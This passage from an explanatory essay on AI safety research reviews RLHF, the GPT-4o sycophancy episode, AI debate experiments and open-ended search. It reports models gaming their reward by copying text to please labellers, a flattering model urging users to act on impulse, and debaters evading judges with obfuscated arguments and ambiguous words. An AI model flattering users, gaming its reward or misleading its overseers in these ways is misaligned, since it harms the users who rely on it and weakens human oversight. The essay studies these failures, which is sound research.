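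In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human preferences to fine-tune GPT-2. They thought the research mattered for safety because people express complicated values in language, and because more ambitious schemes in which AI systems help people to judge, such as debate, also use language. They thought it mattered for making AI more capable because a model that only imitates examples does not learn to correct the mistakes it makes when it writes on its own.

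GPT-2 could already write, which gave the team a much better starting point than an agent that acts at random. They also built the reward model from GPT-2, so that it would understand the text it was judging. But a language model that trains hard against a learned reward may drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

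*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ).

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the answer's probability under the model being trained, and ρ is its probability under the original model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as before loses about 0.46 points. When the team left out the penalty, the model produced enthusiastic gibberish.

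The method worked well for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, in which people picked the best of four continuations of a story, labellers preferred the new model's "vividly descriptive" writing to the original model's 86 per cent of the time.

Summaries were harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the text, skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, but they also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human summary 97 per cent of the time, which suggests they were not judging quality. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The model had learned to satisfy that shortcut rather than to do what the researchers wanted, although copying did help with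 accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries, 26 contained only claims that the post supported, against 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2.

A more alarming example came from a programming error that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest possible ratings while keeping its text fluent. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a training run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt production.

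Ziegler and colleagues had also collected new comparisons throughout training on summaries, which made the software complicated and poor labelling hard to catch. They planned to collect comparisons in batches instead, as Stiennon and others did in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon's team gathered a batch of comparisons, fitted the reward model, used it to train the language model, and repeated these steps if necessary. They also started with a model already trained on example summaries.

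OpenAI then applied this procedure to the much wider range of requests from its customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each request, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The data sets were small for language model training, with about 13,000 requests for imitation and 33,000 for ranking.

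Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and it still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a question's false premise.

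The training also made the models worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text. They say that InstructGPT follows the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not human values in general. Labellers who produced none of the training data liked the models about as much as those who produced it, which is reassuring, but OpenAI had hired both groups.

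### What transferred, and why OpenAI used it

The comparisons, the reward model and the formula connecting them changed little between the 2017 work on robots and InstructGPT, a language model. Most of the other parts had to be rebuilt, so the 2017 paper alone would not have been enough to build InstructGPT. The 2017 agents had no pretrained model, no penalty for drifting away from one, and no stage like the one in which GPT-3 learned to imitate human answers. OpenAI also switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

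The finding that people have to give feedback throughout training applied only partly to language models. For style, Ziegler and colleagues got equally good results from comparisons collected in advance. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on comparisons collected during training 71 per cent of the time. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were between outputs of models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The more general lesson, that a system may learn to please its judges without doing the task, applied fully.

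MIRI's theorems had no influence comparable to RLHF's, and the quality of the research is only part of the reason. Several of RLHF's developers worked at a company that was building language models, so they did not have to persuade an outside developer to use it. The method also required no new architecture, since OpenAI could add it at the end of training. Most importantly, it made the product better, because even a company that cared nothing about safety would have wanted a model that did what customers asked.

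### Whether it sped up commercial AI

Some people in AI safety regard that last advantage as the main problem. ChatGPT was released in late 2022 and, by one analyst's estimate, had 100 million monthly users two months later. If RLHF made ChatGPT possible, safety researchers may have helped start a commercial race that left less time to make stronger systems safe. The formula used earlier to compare early and late work leaves out this possible harm, because it includes only the harm from wrong changes to a design and not the side effects of right ones.

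In defending this work, Christiano says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the deeper problems that such training would have. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would study its failures and build something better. Many proposals that are more complicated, including debate, also need a reward learned from expensive human judgements. He thinks most of the useful safety work will happen once researchers have systems closer to the dangerous kind, so slowing progress a little before then gains less than it seems to.

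He also argues that RLHF had little effect on revenue at the time of writing. He thinks that imitating good answers works nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on training language models, made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

In the discussion, one critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. The critic added that the only other laboratory to have set up RLHF by then was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano answered that ChatGPT was also easier to use, was built for conversation, and showed the public several years of progress at once. Its underlying model had also improved since GPT-3.

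They came closer to agreement when they put numbers on the effect, though neither had a way to measure it. The critic had estimated all investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the total effect of releasing ChatGPT was to bring it forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because ChatGPT might have intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

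The available comparisons don't show how much RLHF improved on imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning on a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, but text-davinci-003 may also have had different training data. Because text-davinci-002 already depended on human ratings, the comparison also doesn't show how well a model would do without human feedback.

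The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling it "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly after its release in early 2023. Gwern Branwen had guessed that its developers used imitation alone, but another commenter thought Microsoft might simply have trained it poorly.

Ouyang and colleagues provide better evidence, and it counts somewhat against Christiano. About 73 per cent of the time, their labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a version trained only on human examples. But the reward model had learned from the same kind of labeller, which gives InstructGPT an advantage in this test. A preference for one answer over another is also weak evidence of how many people would pay for the product.

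Another critic of this defence argued that if companies would have developed RLHF without safety researchers, the work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing AI capabilities. Christiano replied that most research speeds up results that would have come anyway, and that doing something sooner, or in a better form, can matter a great deal. He also said that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the dilemma but doesn't show whether the benefits outweighed the harm, because having RLHF sooner gave safety researchers more time to work with it and also gave companies more time to sell it.

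Christiano had expected methods that build on RLHF, such as debate, to start giving interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3. They turned out to need models about a hundred times larger, so the research that was supposed to justify developing RLHF early had to wait anyway. He calls this the most compelling argument against the value of the early work, because researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that did work on small models.

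On this evidence, the early work was clearly influential and probably sped up commercial AI by days to months. Whether it was good on balance depends mostly on how much the deeper safety research gained from the head start, which nobody has carefully estimated.

### The GPT-4o flattery episode

Critics also worried that RLHF would hide problems by training models to produce answers that merely look good. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, instead made one of these problems obvious. The new version was sycophantic, seeking the user's approval at the expense of being right or helpful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

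OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause this. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward probably encouraged flattery. OpenAI also believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery. The model's memory of earlier conversations may have worsened the problem in some cases. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these causes, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

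The failure resembles the robot hand and the copied summaries, but it was harder to catch. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Their approval was poor evidence, since people who enjoy flattery will give a flattering model good marks. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update because those users had responded well.

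OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said that releasing the update had been the wrong decision. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when its measurements looked good.

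This speed supports the earlier point that developers can correct the last stage of training quickly. In Collingridge's terms, control was easy, at least for the company, partly because users noticed the flattery within days. A model that misled people more subtly might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

### Automatically checked answers

Since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, developers have relied much more on rewards that need no human opinion. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a programming task comes with tests, software can check each attempt and give the reward. DeepSeek's R1 learned mathematics and programming largely this way. Its developers still used reward models trained on preferences to make the finished system helpful and harmless.

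OpenAI described a similar mixture in 2025. Its models first imitated good answers and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following the company's written rules, and for being liked by users. Companies seldom publish how much weight they give each reward, so outsiders in late 2026 can only estimate the balance. Automatic checks have probably replaced human comparisons as the main way to improve mathematics and programming, but they have not done so for tone, tact or deciding when to refuse a request.

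Many requests have no answer that software can check. In the data that Ouyang and colleagues used for their rankings, about 46 per cent of requests were to generate text and another 11 per cent were for ideas. Only about a fifth were in categories where one answer is often clearly right, such as answering questions or extracting facts. The share of requests with checkable answers is probably higher now, because people use AI for far more programming than they did in 2022, but it won't reach 100 per cent.

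AI systems can also replace some of the human judges. Christiano says his team discussed early on the possibility that a good enough language model might predict what people would prefer, so that nobody had to collect new comparisons. The rest of the method stays the same, and a model may still learn to exploit its judge.

Automatic checks bring back the problem that RLHF was meant to solve, because someone again has to define success in a form that software can measure. A program can pass its tests without doing what the customer wanted, just as a robot can satisfy a badly written reward formula. Someone must also identify a fault before software can check for it. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied could reduce flattery because a test for it already existed, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI had only a few testers who felt that something was wrong. If a task is too hard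 for people to judge and has no answer that software can check, a developer who wants to train a model on it needs some way to help the human judges.

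## Testing AI debate with people first

One way to help the judges is to have a second AI system argue with the first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. At the time, no system could argue well in ordinary language, so researchers first tested the idea with people in place of the AI systems. Language models have since learned to debate, so researchers can now check how well the people stood in for them.

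### How a debate works

Each system sees the question and states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each system for winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of either point but can judge both once the systems raise them. The debate doesn't have to cover everything about Alaska and Bali. If both sides are skilled, each picks its strongest line of argument, so a single line is evidence of how the rest would go. Similarly, a beginner at Go can watch one game between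 two professionals, count the score at the end, and guess who is the better player.

The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while an honest opponent needs to find only one place where it fails. If the claim is true, systems trained to win debates will learn to be honest, and people can then use their answers without holding a debate each time. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test. They worried, among other things, that judges might side with whatever they already believed.

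They also compared debate with results from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. If the judge is a program that can do only quick calculations, by itself it can answer only the easy questions in a class called P. If one system proposes answers and the judge checks them, together they can also solve the problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a finished sudoku. RLHF is similar, because people have to recognise a good answer when they see one. If two systems debate over many rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which includes problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take a computer an enormous amount of time.

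Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all. But Alice also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether it is prime, and Alice loses.

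The judge did some addition and one small check. Bob had the harder job, since he had to know at every step which half was wrong. The proof assumes Bob can do this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

### The experiment with six pixels

The 2018 paper reports one formal experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two players could see the whole picture. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then chose between the two digits and was right 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

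Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, but the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them fooled the judge, which made the test harder. The liar had to name a digit at the start. Without that rule, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4 per cent.

The debaters could not misreport a pixel. They were also untrained, and a program chose each of their moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations. Irving and colleagues wanted to help a judge who reasons less well than the debaters, but they tested a judge who sees less of the image because that was easier to arrange.

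### People in place of machines

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed the next step in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Whether debate works depends partly on how well people reason, which researchers could study immediately by having people play the debaters too. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify the judge's existing tendencies. It would help a careful judge reach better answers, but a prejudiced one might do worse because debaters would learn to exploit the prejudice. They didn't know which kind of judge most people would be. OpenAI's summary of the essay, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists*, expected lessons from human debates to carry over to machines.

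A useful experiment needs a question that the experimenters can answer but the judge can't, and a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The judge must be able to check some facts, and the liar mustn't give himself away through his tone of voice or the time he takes to invent things. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could have caught most human liars by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and this might not work on a machine.

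They also tried debates between experts in computer science. In the first, the layperson present sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never realised what had gone wrong.

OpenAI ran longer trials in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They set the target this high because an honest debater should almost always win if honesty has a real advantage.

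Debates without strict rules did not work reliably, even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore had the debaters choose one disputed claim each round and argue only about that claim. The last round decided the debate.

The liars then took advantage of ambiguous words. In the ice puzzle, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The liar used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when the opponent attacked the first part of this argument, and the ice and air together when the opponent attacked the second. To stop this, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier round, who doesn't know which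 meaning will be convenient later. Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so for human debaters the team suggested using a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

By December 2020, the trials had exposed a problem that the team could not fix. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains an error, but doesn't know where the error is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error either.

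Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it isn't prime, but at the time nobody knew which primes divide it. Suppose a liar says it is prime. He picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could do that reliably could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

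A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than finding its factors. But Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, the liar picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first half is false.) The liar then defends each claim with two more. To defend A, he picks a new statement B, which also has an even chance of being true. He claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both of these claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and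 which one depends on B. He defends the second claim in the same way, with another new statement. There are now four claims, one of them false, and each further round doubles the number of claims without adding a false one. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

An honest argument can be as long as a dishonest one, and a liar can always claim that it contains a mistake somewhere. In either case, the judge sees one debater defend a long argument and the other reject it, and almost every step that anyone checks looks correct. Bob could win the debate about primes only because the proof put no limit on how much he could calculate.

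Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The trials showed that people could often construct such arguments in ordinary language, and Barnes and Christiano believed they could do it for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that debate might still work if an argument was short enough to search for errors, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few errors. But they thought neither kind of argument could justify many important decisions. An expert may know the right answer from long experience without being able to break the reasoning into steps a layperson can check.

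### When language models began to debate

In two experiments in 2022, human debaters took one or two turns each, and the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and members of New York University's debate team. The judges had to answer hard questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge short passages, which software marked as genuine.

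Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. They meant this to represent the worst case for RLHF, where a system has learned to sound right and the judge can't tell whether it is. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy only partway through the study.

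When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also bad at lying. As a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, it fooled judges only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people. Michael and colleagues expected debate to become more accurate and consultancy less accurate as AI systems became more skilled.

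In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions from the same collection. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

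| Study | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In both studies, as in the experiment with digits, the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested judges who had the same information as the debaters but less skill. It used nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and science, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and mostly weaker language models as judges.

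Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges who had not seen the text also did better with debate than when they answered without help, which is a harder test, though a judge who could read the text did better still. When the judge lacked only skill, debate helped a little or not at all.

The difference plausibly comes from whether the debaters can give the judge new facts. A judge who hasn't read a story learns something from every genuine quotation, and if one debater leaves out an important passage, the other can supply it. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the facts, so the debaters can offer only reasoning. A judge who can't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct. The mathematics result is more worrying because a system far more intelligent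 than people would also reason better than they do, not just know more facts.

Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because developers train language models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates. They also did not train their debaters to win, and the theory predicts honesty only after such training. In another version of the experiment, the AI system chose which answer to defend. Judges trusted a consultant as much when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Judges were much better at noticing wrong choices in debates, so training on their verdicts would be less likely to reinforce a system's mistakes.

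On questions with no agreed answer, debate may favor the debater who is sincere rather than the one who is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied such questions, including moral ones. If a model is more convincing when it argues for what it believes, debate will help a judge find out what the model thinks, but the model may still be wrong.

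### Repairs to the theory, and the trials of 2026

In the original proof, the honest debater might need twice as many steps each time the problem grows by one unit. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater's steps grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially more. If that power is two, a problem of size 50 takes 2,500 steps, compared with about a million billion if the steps double with each unit. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random.

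This did not remove obfuscated arguments from debates that split a question into smaller ones. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which does not require the honest debater to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides an argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

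In the second round of the liar's recipe, exactly one of the four claims is false, so an honest estimator can give each a 75 per cent chance of being true. To do better, the liar would have to know which claims deserve a higher or lower number, but he built the argument from statements whose truth he doesn't know either. The new rules also make things harder for honest provers. The proof's guarantee that they can win applies only if their argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities would not change its conclusion. It is unclear how many answers to practical questions have a stable argument.

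Recent trials have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), human judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. If debate had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3 per cent of the time. With weaker language models as judges, accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so it provides no statistical support.

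*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) returns to the earlier concern about judges, using speeches that vary the style of argument but keep the same evidence and conclusion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate. It covers the use that matters most for training, where a weak judge's verdict becomes a stronger model's reward.

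### Which findings carried over

Michael and colleagues' prediction about skill carried over best to AI debate. They based it on comparing people with only one model, GPT-4, and it held when Khan and colleagues compared debaters and consultants of varying persuasiveness. The human debates were a poor guide to how GPT-4 debated in 2023, because it couldn't argue or lie as well as a student debater, but they were a better guide to the following year's experiments.

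OpenAI's failures in 2019 also look more informative now than they might have then. The team had tried questions about hidden texts but settled on physics because it wanted judges to face unfamiliar concepts. Debate was unreliable on the physics questions, and five years later it gave Kenton and colleagues' model judges little or no help with mathematics and logic. But debates about stories the judge had not read worked with human debaters and then with good enough models. Debate's success seems to have depended more on what the judge lacked than on whether people or machines did the arguing. The comparison is rough, though, because the judges in OpenAI's trials were people and most of Kenton's were weak models.

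It is harder to say whether obfuscated arguments carried over from human debaters to models. Disputes about a short story can usually be settled with a quotation, which leaves little room for an argument with many doubtful steps, and Khan's and Kenton's debaters had no training that might have led them to discover the tactic. Barnes suggested in the discussion of her results that people may not be naturally good at it, so a capable model could be better. So far the finding has mainly influenced theory, including the 2025 protocol, which addresses a problem that people ran into while debating a question about icebergs, more than two years before Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a debater.

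The debate rules that OpenAI developed had less effect on later experiments. Neither Michael's team nor Khan's used cross-examination, although it suits machines better than people. Both relied instead on length limits and verified quotations. Mathematics and logic would be a better place to try cross-examination, because debaters there have no text to quote.

Replacing human judges with language models is a less reliable shortcut. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were right 12 percentage points more often than model judges. In the October 2026 trial, people improved where weaker models often did not. Experiments with model judges are cheap enough to run by the million, but they may underestimate how much debate would help a person.

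Debate has had much less influence on products than RLHF, and little public evidence suggests that companies train their main models with it. Debate needs a second system and a longer exchange for every judgement, and it helps most on questions that people can't yet judge by themselves. Starting with people still saved time, because interesting experiments on debate needed much larger language models than Christiano had expected. A team that waited for suitable models would have learned nothing about evasive debaters or hidden flaws until about 2023.

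## Open-ended search, a method that changed under study

Debate kept its basic design when language models replaced human debaters. Open-ended search, which looks for endless novelty instead of the best answer to one question, changed much more. When three researchers analysed its safety in 2020, it mostly meant evolving simple agents in simulated worlds. By the time another group analysed its safety in 2026, language models were rewriting their own software. Comparing the two analyses shows how much early safety work can still apply after a method changes this much.

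### Search without a target

In most machine learning, a programmer picks a measure of success, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly, and trains the program to score higher on it. In open-ended search, the programmer sets up conditions in which new things keep appearing and hopes that some of them will be valuable. The inspiration is biological evolution, which produced the human brain without aiming at it.

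Thomas Ray's Tierra (1991) is an early example. Ray put a short self-copying program into a computer's memory and let its descendants change and compete. Without Ray designing them, parasites evolved that used other programs' code to copy themselves, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

POET, from 2019, also evolves the challenges. It pairs each simulated agent with an obstacle course, makes small changes to the courses, and sometimes moves agents between courses. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, explain that POET's agents can eventually solve courses that agents trained directly on those courses cannot, because skills learned on one course help with another. POET eventually stops producing anything new, however, because its designers gave it a limited range of terrain to vary.

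In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, proposed reaching AGI by a related route, with an algorithm that would design neural networks, invent their learning methods, and generate the environments they learn in. He argued that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones once there is enough computing power, as happened in computer vision from about 2012. Evolution also shows that a simple process can produce general intelligence, but it took an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows whether a program could take enough shortcuts.

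Clune thought this path more dangerous than building AI piece by piece. Researchers would have less control over the result and would probably understand it less. Agents that had to compete to survive might evolve violence and deception. Somebody might also make sudden progress by happening to combine the right ingredients, and might not realise it until afterwards. He published anyway, partly because he expected society to pursue the fastest path to AI whatever he did. That argument is hard to reconcile with his appeal for more people to work on the path.

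### Three levels of goals

The following year, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) asked how such a search could depart from what its designer wanted. The paper distinguished three levels. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get, including that nobody is harmed. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the experimenter writes into the algorithm. The *agent incentives* are the drives the resulting agents develop.

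Evolution illustrates all three if we imagine that somebody ran it to produce a beneficial general intelligence. Producing that intelligence would be the ideal objective, but the explicit incentive is only to survive and reproduce. The agent incentives include hunger and sexual desire, which helped our ancestors do both.

Harm can arise when the explicit incentives differ from the ideal objective. This happens in directed search too, as with the badly written reward formulas that RLHF was meant to replace, but someone who wants an accurate classifier can at least reward accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is usually a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules and has to wait to see what products emerge. Clune's violent agents would be a failure of this sort,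 because the designer rewarded survival while hoping for intelligence.

The agents' own incentives can also differ from the explicit ones. Hunger helped people survive when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. An artificial agent could likewise acquire a drive that works well during training but does damage once its surroundings change. People might also be unable to tell what an evolved agent wants, or whether it would mind being switched off.

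Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that closing the second gap may sometimes be a mistake, though most AI safety researchers would try to close both. People use contraception, make art and care about justice, and much of this would disappear if they tried only to have as many descendants as possible. On this view, almost everything worthwhile about humanity came from departing from evolution's incentive, so a designer might want agents that can move beyond the incentives they are given.

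The example is weak because the people judging the result are products of it. An agent that outgrows its incentives might adopt aims that humans find much worse. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the outcome may depend on whether there are objective moral truths that intelligent agents could discover by reasoning. Philosophers still disagree about whether such truths exist, so they are a poor basis for a safety plan.

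They also left open whether anyone can control an open-ended search at all. Breeders have produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape what evolution has made. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest.

### Two proposed experiments

One of their proposed experiments would measure how predictable a search is. Researchers would run the search for a fixed time, make many copies of it, give each copy a different stream of random numbers, and see how far the copies diverge. Biologists have asked the same question about life on Earth since Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying its history from the start.

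Suppose a run might produce either cooperative or aggressive agents, and researchers fork it into 20 copies halfway through. If 19 copies end with cooperative agents, events before the fork probably determined the outcome, and a designer could concentrate on getting the early stages right. If the copies split ten to ten, chance events after the fork determined it, and researchers could learn little about the other copies from a safety test on one. Forking at several points in the run would show when the outcome became hard to change. But the experiment measures predictability rather than safety, since all 20 copies might produce aggressive agents.

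Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed an experiment on what they call selective discovery, to test whether a search can find wanted designs without ever evaluating forbidden ones. This matters when the evaluation itself can do damage, as when a robot tries out a movement that breaks it. They suggested using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts solutions into niches and keeps the best one found for each. Given a list of niches to fill and a list to avoid, the algorithm would have to find excellent solutions for the wanted niches without ever discovering a high-scoring one for a forbidden niche. In a simpler version, a program would search for as many ways of moving as possible without testing any that crashes into a wall.

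A program normally learns that a design is bad by trying it. To avoid trying it, the program has to predict the result from designs it has already tested, which is difficult because a search for novelty keeps moving away from those. Never testing a forbidden design is also a demanding standard, because small risks add up. If each new design has a one in 1,000 chance of being a forbidden one that the program failed to recognise, then over 1,000 attempts the chance of testing at least one is about 63 per cent.

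They also suggested guiding the search with learned models of human preferences, as in RLHF, and developing automatic ways to understand unfamiliar neural networks. They made few firm recommendations because they thought the evidence was too thin.

### Language models take over the search

An open-ended search needs a way to generate variations and a way to decide which ones to keep. Older systems usually generated variations at random and used a simple formula to choose between them. Most random changes to a computer program break it, and a formula can easily give noise a high score. In 2022 Lehman and others used a language model trained on code to make the changes instead.

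Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that language models could do both jobs. Because the models have learned from human writing, they can make sensible changes to a program and estimate what people would find interesting. The researchers did not think language models were open-ended by themselves, because a model trained on fixed data eventually stops surprising anyone who knows that data well enough. They expected language models combined with open-ended search to go much further than either alone.

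Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system of this kind. Its name refers to a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, some Python code, and two tools for running commands and editing files. The system then repeats four steps:

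1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
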